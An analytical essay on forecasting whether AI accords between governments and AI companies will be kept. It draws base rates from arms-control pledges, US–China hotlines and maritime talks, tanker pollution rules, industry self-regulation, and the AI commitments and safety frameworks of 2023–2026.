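The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement have lasted for decades without a treaty, so an agreement can survive without legal force. But both involve regular work for their members, whose officials have to license exports against shared lists. Most AI accords so far, from summit declarations to the US–China dialogue and incident channel, are non-binding and create no such routine. Their closest precedents are political pledges, hotlines and official talks.

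### Why governments avoid binding themselves

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines cases in which a state announced restraint without a treaty. A government can do this quickly, fit the measures to its own forces and change them later. A US president also avoids needing a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But such steps usually come without agreed verification, and a government can easily reverse them.

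These features also make the compliance rates of pledges and treaties hard to compare. Vague wording leaves few clear breaches to count, and without inspectors some of those go unnoticed. A government can also drop a pledge without giving notice, so counts of announced exits miss even more abandoned pledges than abandoned treaties.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also promised to help each other investigate cybercrime and to set up two working groups and a hotline. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China agreed because the United States was threatening sanctions.

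*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American cybersecurity company FireEye, has the best public data. It attributes 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 to 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China. Of those break-ins, 182 were on American networks. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the number of break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to a handful by mid-2016.

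The pledge cannot explain most of that fall, because the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and stopping officials from using state resources for private gain. FireEye thought these changes, along with public exposure of the hacking, explained the fall better than the pledge did.

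The fall may also be smaller than it looks. FireEye saw more of the attacks on its own customers than of those on other companies, and one critic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was small. The Council on Foreign Relations raised the possibility that Chinese hackers had become stealthier or moved to other targets. It cited a report by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

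Lawfare published a more favourable reading, in which theft from American companies quickly fell to almost nothing after the pledge. It argued that security companies had partly taken the place of inspectors, since their published data showed each government that the other was making progress. That could matter for AI accords, which will often lack inspectors too. But FireEye still found 13 groups breaking into American, European and Japanese companies after the pledge, so "almost nothing" seems too generous.

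Break-ins are also an imperfect measure of compliance, because the pledge banned only theft that a government knowingly supported for commercial purposes. Spying on a company for military secrets was still allowed, and FireEye noted that stolen navigation technology, for example, could serve either purpose. Fortune (2016) reported that FireEye knew of at least two American companies hacked that year but had seen no evidence that the hackers took data. A senior American official was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

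By late 2018 the US government had decided that China was not keeping its pledge. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said in November that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, and the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said their activity violated China's commitment. China denied it. Neither government had renounced the pledge, and both had reaffirmed it in October 2017.

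The pledge formally survived for five years, but the United States alleged cheating within that time. A forecaster in 2015 who gave a high chance both to formal survival and to there being no such allegation would have been right only about the first. The pledge held best while the threat of sanctions was recent, which suggests that forecasters should ask what a party stands to lose by breaking a promise, and how long it will stand to lose it.

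### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its short-range ground-launched nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The START I treaty, which they had signed that July, had taken most of a decade to negotiate.

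These presidential nuclear initiatives led to very large cuts. Russia said in 2018 that it had reduced its tactical nuclear weapons by three-quarters and put the rest in central storage. Because the initiatives did not provide for verification, other governments had to rely on their own intelligence to check this claim.

The cuts may have required less sacrifice than their size suggests. Bidgood and Revill report that the US Navy already wanted to take nuclear Tomahawk missiles off its surface ships, and that Bush's national security adviser thought one of the cancelled missiles was "a terrible program". The failed coup in Moscow that August had made Washington worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. Both governments also wanted to save money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush was prepared to act even if Gorbachev did nothing.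 An agreement can therefore destroy thousands of weapons and still be fairly shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

Russia's reasons for complying weakened later. American officials began to complain publicly in 2004, and in 2020 the US government judged that Russia no longer felt bound to eliminate all nuclear warheads for its ground forces. Yet the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, a summary of a later American compliance report, lists Russia as complying with the initiatives. The pledges were speeches, and nobody defined their terms precisely, so verdicts can differ. A forecaster would do better to judge each pledge separately. Russia probably kept its pledge to move warheads into storage, but probably did not keep its pledge to eliminate those of its ground forces.

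States do not always reciprocate restraint as Gorbachev did in 1991. When he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, the Reagan administration dismissed this as a publicity stunt and kept testing. Bidgood and Revill, who caution that they studied only three cases, suggest that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their forces. By 1991 both superpowers had largely finished a round of modernisation. The United States and China are in the middle of building up AI, so if one of them paused a training run on its own, 1985 would probably be a better guide than 1991 to how the other would respond.

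### Whether states keep soft law less often

Two large research projects compared binding and non-binding commitments. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, which David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff edited in 1998, found high compliance with binding commitments, partly because governments promised only what they knew they could deliver. Non-binding commitments were often more ambitious and sometimes changed behaviour more. In 1987, for instance, the countries around the North Sea pledged to halve the nutrients they released into vulnerable waters by 1995. Most met the target for phosphorus and missed it for nitrogen. Missing the nitrogen target would lower their compliance rate, even though a cautious treaty that everyone kept might have done less for the sea.

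*Commitment and Compliance*, which Dinah Shelton edited in 2000, covered human rights, trade and arms control as well as the environment. Its contributors found that states sometimes keep soft law as well as they keep treaties. One case was a UN resolution that called for large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas to stop by the end of 1992. The main fishing nations largely complied, but the United States was threatening trade sanctions against those that did not, much as it would later do before the 2015 cyber pledge.

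Lamberth and Scharre think that legal status matters little in arms control, and they cite cases in which states showed restraint without any agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs.

All these comparisons suffer from a selection effect, because governments choose the legal form after considering what they are promising. They may leave a promise non-binding because they doubt they can keep it, which lowers the compliance rate for soft law. They may also do so because the promise takes no effort to keep and isn't worth a treaty, which raises the rate. The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons looks like the second kind. Nobody has measured how far the two effects cancel out, so making a particular accord binding might still matter even though soft and hard law have similar records.

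Whether a commitment is legally binding can be a misleading guide to whether a state will keep it, as the history of biological weapons shows. Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969 without a treaty, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the binding ban that followed in 1972 and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nixon's advisers had concluded that the weapons had little military value, but Soviet leaders evidently disagreed.

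The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto estimates members' average compliance with their summit promises at roughly 70%, but it scores only a selection of the promises and gives credit for actions governments would have taken anyway.

### Hotlines and maritime talks between Washington and Beijing

Some coverage compared the new AI incident channel to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. That hotline is an encouraging precedent, since the two governments used it dozens of times during the Cold War, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). But the United States' long record of such arrangements with China is a closer match.

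Freeman and McFarland describe seven arrangements that the United States and China created between 1998 and 2020, or about one every three years. They are a presidential telephone link and a maritime safety agreement (both 1998), a telephone link between the defence ministries (2008), two memoranda on military activities and encounters (2014), a cybercrime hotline (2016) and a working group on crisis communications (2020). Neither government seems to have formally ended any of them, but their record in crises is much worse.

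| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999, US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001, mid-air collision near Hainan | China took between 12 and 24 hours to answer American calls |
| 2009, Chinese ships surround a US surveillance ship | Nobody answered the phone, and officials spoke about 24 hours later |
| 2016, China seizes a US underwater drone | Neither side seems to have used the defence link |
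| 2020, China fears a US attack before the American election | The top US general reached his counterpart and reassured him |
| 2022, Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | US defence leaders could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023, US shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined the call |

Most of these cases come from Freeman and McFarland. *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum, 2022) gives the longer delay for 2001, and The Standard describes the 2009 case. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) adds that the American defence secretary tried to call within hours of the balloon's destruction.

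China responded promptly in one crisis out of seven. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. The true rate may be higher, because writers explaining why hotlines fail look for examples of failure, and a call that calmed a dispute might never become public.

Morris and Marcrum explain that Chinese officers may not talk to foreign militaries in a crisis until civilian leaders approve what they will say. Freeman and McFarland add that Beijing regards hotlines as seatbelts for speeders that encourage the United States to operate close to China. The 2020 call went through when China feared an attack and wanted to know what the Americans intended, whereas in 2023 the Americans wanted to explain something they had already done. China might therefore answer quickly if a dangerous AI model of unknown origin were spreading through its networks, but slowly if Washington called to complain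 about a Chinese model.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for the two governments to get into the habit of talking. That habit may not be enough. The two militaries regularly used the defence link for routine business, according to Morris and Marcrum, and it still failed in most crises.

The maritime safety agreement has the longest record. It committed the United States and China to little more than further talks, though these eventually produced rules for encounters at sea and in the air (The Diplomat, 2017). In December 2020 Chinese officers failed to join a video meeting (The Diplomat, 2020). China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed in April 2024. The two militaries met under the agreement again in November 2025 (CGTN, *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting*, 2025) and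 in May 2026 (CGTN, 2026).

Suspensions like this are common. Carnegie Endowment (2021) observed that military contacts often suffer when wider relations worsen, and that Chinese officials in particular have a history of suspending crisis channels. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014) records that the United States, too, cut off military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989.

China suspended many or all military contacts in 1999, 2008, 2010 and 2022. Four suspensions in the 28 years since 1998 imply about a 14% chance of a suspension starting each year, and a 37% chance of at least one in three years. But the suspensions lasted only about three years in total, so the chance that contacts are suspended on any given date is about 11%.

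MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI dialogue. That would remove one source of conflict, but three of the four suspensions followed disputes over Taiwan, and another such dispute could interrupt the AI dialogue even if nobody raised Taiwan there.

### Starting rates for the AI dialogue and channel

The earlier question was whether the dialogue and channel will both be in use on 30 September 2029. The first condition is that neither government has a public decision in effect to end or suspend them. Based on the record of suspensions, the chance that this condition will be met is about 90%.

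The second condition, a session of the dialogue within the previous year, is much harder to meet. Talks between the two countries often stop without either country formally ending them.

| Official talks | First session | What happened within about three years |
|---|---|---|
| Defence consultative talks | 1997 | Still meeting |
| Maritime safety talks | 1998 | Still meeting |
| Defence policy coordination talks | 2006 | Still meeting |
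| Cyber working group | 2013 | China suspended it in 2014 |
| Cybercrime dialogue under the 2015 pledge | 2015 | A successor replaced it in 2017 and met once |
| Crisis communications working group | 2020 | Lapsed by 2022 |
| Nuclear arms control talks | 2023 | China refused a second round in 2024 |
| AI talks in Geneva | 2024 | Stalled after one session |

Three of the eight were still meeting after about three years. Laplace's rule gives 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, less than half of the 89% for a typical executive agreement. The list is short and probably incomplete, and the new dialogue arguably revives the Geneva talks. The three that lasted were regular meetings between the two militaries that began before 2010. The five that began later all failed, including every set of talks about a new technology. The new dialogue has the advantage that both presidents announced it, but the cybercrime dialogue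 had the same advantage and still failed.

The third condition requires at least one publicly confirmed message over the channel. Routine tests would count, and the defence link shows that the two sides are willing to make routine calls, but governments don't always announce them. If the dialogue is still meeting, 60% seems a reasonable guess for this condition. The chance of meeting all three conditions is then about 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, even though it is very likely that neither government will have cancelled anything.

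## Agreements that private companies must carry out

Officials alone can keep the US–China dialogue going. A treaty limiting training runs would also need companies to comply, because they own the data centres and train the models. Google, OpenAI and their Chinese competitors would have to give up training runs they wanted, under a treaty that none of them had signed. Each government would have to turn its promise into rules and enforce them, and each company would have to obey.

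Suppose there is an 80% chance that a government enacts and enforces the limit, and an 85% chance that a given company obeys a limit its government enforces (all figures are invented). The chance that both happen is 0.8 × 0.85, or 68%. A company might also respect the limit without enforcement. If the chance of that is 30%, it adds 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points, for a total of 74%. The forecast for a whole country is lower. If the country has four such companies that act independently, and a violation by any one of them counts as a breach, the chance of compliance is about 0.8 × 0.85^4, or 42%.

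A forecaster should apply this correction only to older rates that don't already include both steps. The rates for missile treaties need it because governments owned the missiles. The figures for the Montreal and Kyoto protocols already include both steps, since they measure what companies and households produced or emitted.

### Equipment rules and discharge limits for oil tankers

Until the 1950s, tankers that had delivered their oil washed out some tanks with seawater, filled others with ballast water, and emptied the oily mixture into the sea. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the loss at about 400 tonnes of oil on an average voyage. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, set two kinds of rule to address this. One limited how much oil captains could discharge, for example to 60 litres per mile on the open sea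 and to 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity over a voyage. The other required owners of large tankers to install separate tanks for ballast water, a system for washing tanks with crude oil, or both, depending on the ship's age.

In 1994 Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters*, reported dramatically higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. By 1991 well over 90% of large tankers had the equipment that the treaty required for their age. Anyone forecasting from costs alone would have expected better compliance with the discharge limits, because separate ballast tanks cost $5 million per tanker and added $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling of the oil could save $17,000 a voyage. Oil companies also supported the discharge limits, and most shipping states objected to the equipment rules.

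Inspectors in any port could see whether a ship had the required equipment, and the port state could detain a ship that didn't. Discharge violations happened at sea, where a patrol had to catch the ship in the act. Beyond the coastal zones, the country where the ship was registered then decided whether to prosecute. The equipment rules also used existing inspections and prevented violations instead of punishing them afterwards. An owner who left out the equipment made that decision once, with the shipyard's knowledge, whereas a captain could break the discharge limit on every voyage.

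The equipment rules and the discharge limits applied to the same countries over the same years, so differences between countries cannot explain the gap. This comparison is therefore better evidence about the design of an agreement than most comparisons between treaties, although it comes from one industry. A requirement that chipmakers build a usage meter into every advanced chip would resemble the equipment rules, while a promise by AI companies to stay below a computing limit would resemble the discharge limits. A forecaster should give the promise a lower rate, even if it costs the companies less.

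### Chemical plants and banks

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore requires governments to declare certain private plants and open them to international inspectors. In a normal year the inspectors visit more than 200 industrial sites.

In the United States, the delay came from the government. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that applied it to companies until October 1998, and inspections of American plants began only in 2000. The United States was behind on its obligations for about three years, even though its chemical industry had supported the convention. The industry had helped design the inspection rules, and it risked losing exports if the country stayed out, because members restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members.

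The Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence that companies will let foreign inspectors in when governments order them to. It is weaker evidence that companies will accept limits that cost them a lot of money, since they were not selling nerve agents and had little business to give up. The convention's inspectors also mostly check sites that governments have declared. A member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

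Financial standards put pressure on companies because regulators can limit their access to markets. In 1988 central bankers from a dozen rich countries agreed in Basel that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The agreement was not a treaty, but regulators in New York and London could restrict foreign banks that fell short, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard. Banks then found ways to meet it while taking more risk, for instance by moving loans off their balance sheets. Several banks that failed or needed rescue in 2008 had reported more than the minimum capital shortly before.

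Governments have also been slow to adopt later versions of the Basel rules. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all missed the January 2023 deadline for the latest version.

Standards against money laundering show a similar gap between rules and results. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, can put a country on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. It reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into their rules, up from 36% ten years earlier. But it judged that banks and other firms were preventing money laundering effectively in very few of the countries it had assessed. If an AI accord were enforced through access to chips or customers, a forecaster could expect most governments to write the required rules, but should give a lower probability to those rules achieving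 much.

### Self-regulation with and without sanctions

The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt more than 100 management practices and report its own progress each year. King and Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

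King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using data up to 1996. They found no evidence that members cut their emissions faster, and in some of their models members improved more slowly. Companies with higher emissions than others in their line of business were more likely to join. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members could have concluded that the programme worked.

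Dirtier companies tended to join, which could have distorted this comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, corrected for this partly by using the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they still found no reduction in pollution relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In several of their estimates, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, by 7–9%.

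These studies measured the codes' effect, and a member could have complied fully without reducing its pollution. The code on preventing pollution did not specify how much to cut, and King and Lenox note that a company could have met one of its requirements by using less paper in its offices. In 1990, a forecaster could have given a high probability that members would follow the codes, but should have given a much lower probability that the codes would reduce pollution.

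Several AI accords propose bringing in outsiders as a remedy. Responsible Care did this in 2005, when it made third-party certification compulsory. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found no statistically significant improvement in accidents at 1,460 facilities. The industry's own figures, in the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), show a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but they cover only members, so they cannot show what the programme contributed.

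The American nuclear industry backed its self-regulation with sanctions. Its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes INPO's mission as promoting safety and reliability. INPO inspects its members' plants and relies mostly on peer pressure. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), its findings also affect what members pay the industry's mutual insurer, and federal regulators can revoke the licence of a company that still won't improve. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

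Many researchers regard INPO as a success, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins at once, researchers have no non-members to compare the members with. Regulation protected nuclear companies from much of the competition that AI companies face. The United States doesn't license AI developers, so an auditor who found a serious problem could not ask a regulator to revoke a licence.

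### What AI companies did about their promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting what the models could do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 items and searched for evidence that each company had met each one. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 company-item pairs as 1 or 0, agreed on 76% of them at first, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, and companies ranged from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI).

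The average hides large differences between the items:

| Item | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 of 16 |
| Test for every risk the commitments list | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public safety information with government | 2 of 16 |
| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 of 16 |

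Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they give Palantir no points in the text but full marks in the table of scores.

A score of 0 means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its commitment. Apart from the reporting items, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and some have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. Other scores are too generous. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Some got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images although they made no models that produce them. The 53% therefore measures disclosure, and compliance could be higher or lower.

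Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' commitments are still in place, at least formally, because nobody cancelled them.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and four others joined later. Each framework would set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. About 12 of the 20 companies, or 60%, had published one by March 2025. That count includes a draft from xAI, which missed its own deadline for the final version and published it in August.

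Counting frameworks shows whether companies wrote a policy, but not whether they followed it. In the Seoul text, the companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but each company chose its own thresholds and could change them.

From 2023, Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause if the company's models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever competitors did. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that pausing while others continued might not make anyone safer. The promise had lasted less than two and a half years and had never visibly stopped a training run. A forecaster who asked only whether Anthropic had a published framework would have scored it as compliant both before and after the change. A forecasting question about a company pledge should therefore quote the text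 in force when the question opens and specify how the question resolves if the company rewrites that text.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the standards as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers of control, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and says the accord leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

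The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. There is no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

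A company can meet the December deadline by creating a team and signing a contract. We can tell little from this about what the auditor will be allowed to see, or whether the company has to act on a bad report. The history of Responsible Care after 2005 suggests that auditors alone may change little. Possible legislation gives the companies some reason to take audits seriously, as the threat of stricter regulation did in the nuclear industry, but it is a much vaguer threat than losing a licence.

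### Rates for paperwork and for costly duties

Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but xAI, were also in the study by Wang and colleagues. On the seven items about public reporting, they scored 29 out of 35 points (83%), compared with 64% for all 16 companies. On the three items about protecting model weights, they scored 5 out of 15 (33%). The gap between the two scores supports using separate rates for reporting and for costly duties. The scores also suggest that leading developers do better than a typical signatory on both.

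| Duty | Main evidence | Starting rate per company |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary paperwork, any signatory | Seoul frameworks (60%), public reporting by all 16 companies (64%) | 60% |
| Voluntary paperwork, leading developer | Public reporting by the five companies (83%) | 80% |
| Costly voluntary duty, leading developer | Weight protection by the five companies (33%), plus an allowance for unpublished work | 40% |
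| Costly legal duty that inspectors can check before a company operates | Tanker equipment (over 90%) | 90% |

The 40% estimate is the least certain of these. It is above 33% because companies probably do more to protect their weights than they publish, but nobody knows how much more. The 90% estimate assumes that a government has already passed the law and is enforcing it, so a forecast for the training treaty also has to include the chance of that happening. The 90% would also be too high for a treaty that relied on companies to report their own training runs, because it would have the same problem as the discharge limits.

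For the auditor deadline, 80% per company is probably too low. The date is close, only six companies are involved, and the White House will notice if one of them has no auditor. If each company has a 90% chance of hiring one in time and the six act independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^6, or 53%. They will probably watch and copy one another rather than act independently, so 60% seems reasonable for all six. A question that required each company to name its auditor publicly should get a lower probability, because the reported terms only require companies to hire one.

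The accord may not require one of these companies to delay a profitable model when its auditor objects. If it does, that duty would be costly, and 40% would be a generous starting estimate of the probability that the company would comply when a competitor was about to release a similar model.

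## What states have done with their AI accords since 2023

Since 2023, governments have made AI accords with one another, separate from the promises companies make to governments. These accords are too recent to show much about how long such agreements last, but unlike older precedents, they show what today's governments do after making promises about AI.

To calculate a rate, a forecaster has to separate out the promises that can visibly fail, such as a promise to publish a report before the next summit. A government that promises to promote trustworthy AI can always claim to be doing so.

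### Promises with a date

The table lists promises that governments made jointly, or that a host made on behalf of a group of them. Each has a result that an outsider can check and a deadline no later than February 2026, when the fourth AI summit took place in New Delhi. A strict "yes" means governments delivered on time. A lenient "yes" also allows late or partial delivery.

| Promise | Made by | Deadline | What followed | Strict | Lenient |
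|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the Hiroshima framework of principles for AI developers | G7, 2023 | End of 2023 | Ministers finished it on 1 December | Yes | Yes |
| Meet again after the Bletchley summit | 28 countries and the EU, November 2023 | End of 2024 | Seoul summit, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a scientific report on AI risks | UK, for the Bletchley countries | Next summit | Interim report four days before Seoul | Yes | Yes |
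| Hold an in-person summit in France | UK and France, November 2023 | About November 2024 | Paris summit, February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Develop proposals on thresholds for severe AI risks | 27 countries and the EU, Seoul, May 2024 | Paris summit | The Paris statement contained no thresholds | No | No |
| Hold the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes | United States, for ten members | 20–21 November 2024 | Met in San Francisco on those dates | Yes | Yes |
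| Start negotiating the terms of a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | UN members, September 2024 | September 2025 | Members agreed the terms in August 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Agree elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons | Parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, November 2023 | "Preferably" the end of 2025 | Talks continued into 2026 | No | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned only a meeting in 2024, but the British government announced that South Korea would co-host a virtual summit within six months. The Seoul summit missed that deadline by about three weeks. The scientific report was an interim version, and the full one followed in January 2025. A stricter scorer could count both as failures, which would reduce the strict successes from five to three.

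The promise about thresholds is the most relevant one for the training treaty. At Seoul, ministers wanted to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and a treaty limiting training would need a similar definition. Governments had not produced a shared definition by the Paris summit, and the companies that had made promises at Seoul each set their own thresholds.

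The UN panel shows that governments can set up an institution on time without the support of an important state. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. A forecaster extending the table should add the panel's first report and the first session of the UN dialogue, both due in Geneva in July 2026.

### Aims without a date

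Most of what governments have endorsed has no deadline.

| Accord | Who endorsed it | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Cooperate on the risks of frontier AI |
| US-led political declaration on military AI, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States but not China | Review, test and be able to switch off military AI |
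| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Use military AI responsibly |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Apply more detailed principles, including human control over nuclear decisions |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the United States, the UK and the EU | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI |
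| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or the UK | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the United States or China | Take practical steps such as testing and risk assessment |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Widen access to AI through voluntary cooperation |

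The texts from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, became more specific from one summit to the next. China stopped endorsing them at the second summit and the United States at the third, though both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which requires very little. This pattern fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that states avoid deep agreements they cannot enforce. But the United States also changed presidents between the second and third summits, which alone could explain why it did not endorse the third text.

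Drafters sometimes remove a restraint to attract more support. The United States published its political declaration on military AI in February 2023 with a clause on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The revised version, opened for endorsement that November, left the clause out. A forecaster who reads only the final text will miss this kind of failure, just as a list of treaties in force leaves out failed proposals.

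The endorsers of the political declaration met in March 2024 to discuss how to apply it. They have no inspectors, and armed forces seldom publish their weapons reviews, so nobody can calculate the declaration's compliance rate.

The Council of Europe convention is the only binding treaty in the table. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It was not in force at the end of 2025, but fifteen months is a short time for a treaty, so it is too early to count this as a failure. The convention does not apply to national defence, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. Its entry into force would therefore be weak evidence about a treaty that limits what the United States and China may train.

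### The United States and China before the Washington summit

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they did not agree on any follow-up. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a two-year halt in official talks on AI safety.

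Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on it, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Stan also reports that the US trade representative said chip export controls had not come up.

Progress was much faster in September. Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The next day, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. By 26 September, both governments had announced the channel in writing.

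Two governments can agree this quickly when neither has to give anything up. During the same summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations as saying that time was so short that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The article's suggested agenda included what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what should happen if it does not. Until the two governments settle these points, neither can clearly break its promise about the channel.

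### What each government wrote down

The Washington and Shenzhen summits produced several claims about AI, and the evidence for them varies.

| Claim | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries will hold an AI dialogue (Washington) | In writing | In writing |
| They will open a channel for AI incidents (Washington) | In writing | In writing |
| They will improve military crisis communication (Washington) | In writing | In writing |
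| They will call AI "super intelligence" (Washington) | Not in its list of outcomes, which uses "AI" | In writing |
| AI should always remain under human control (Shenzhen) | In writing, as Xi's view | No joint text |
| Some guardrails are needed (Shenzhen) | Not in its account | Trump's description |
| Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Shenzhen) | Not in its account | Bessent's description |

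Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name. The list of summit outcomes published by Xinhua, China's state news agency, does not mention such an agreement. Forecasters have reason to be careful with one-sided claims about weapons when one government can announce an agreement about a word that the other then doesn't use.

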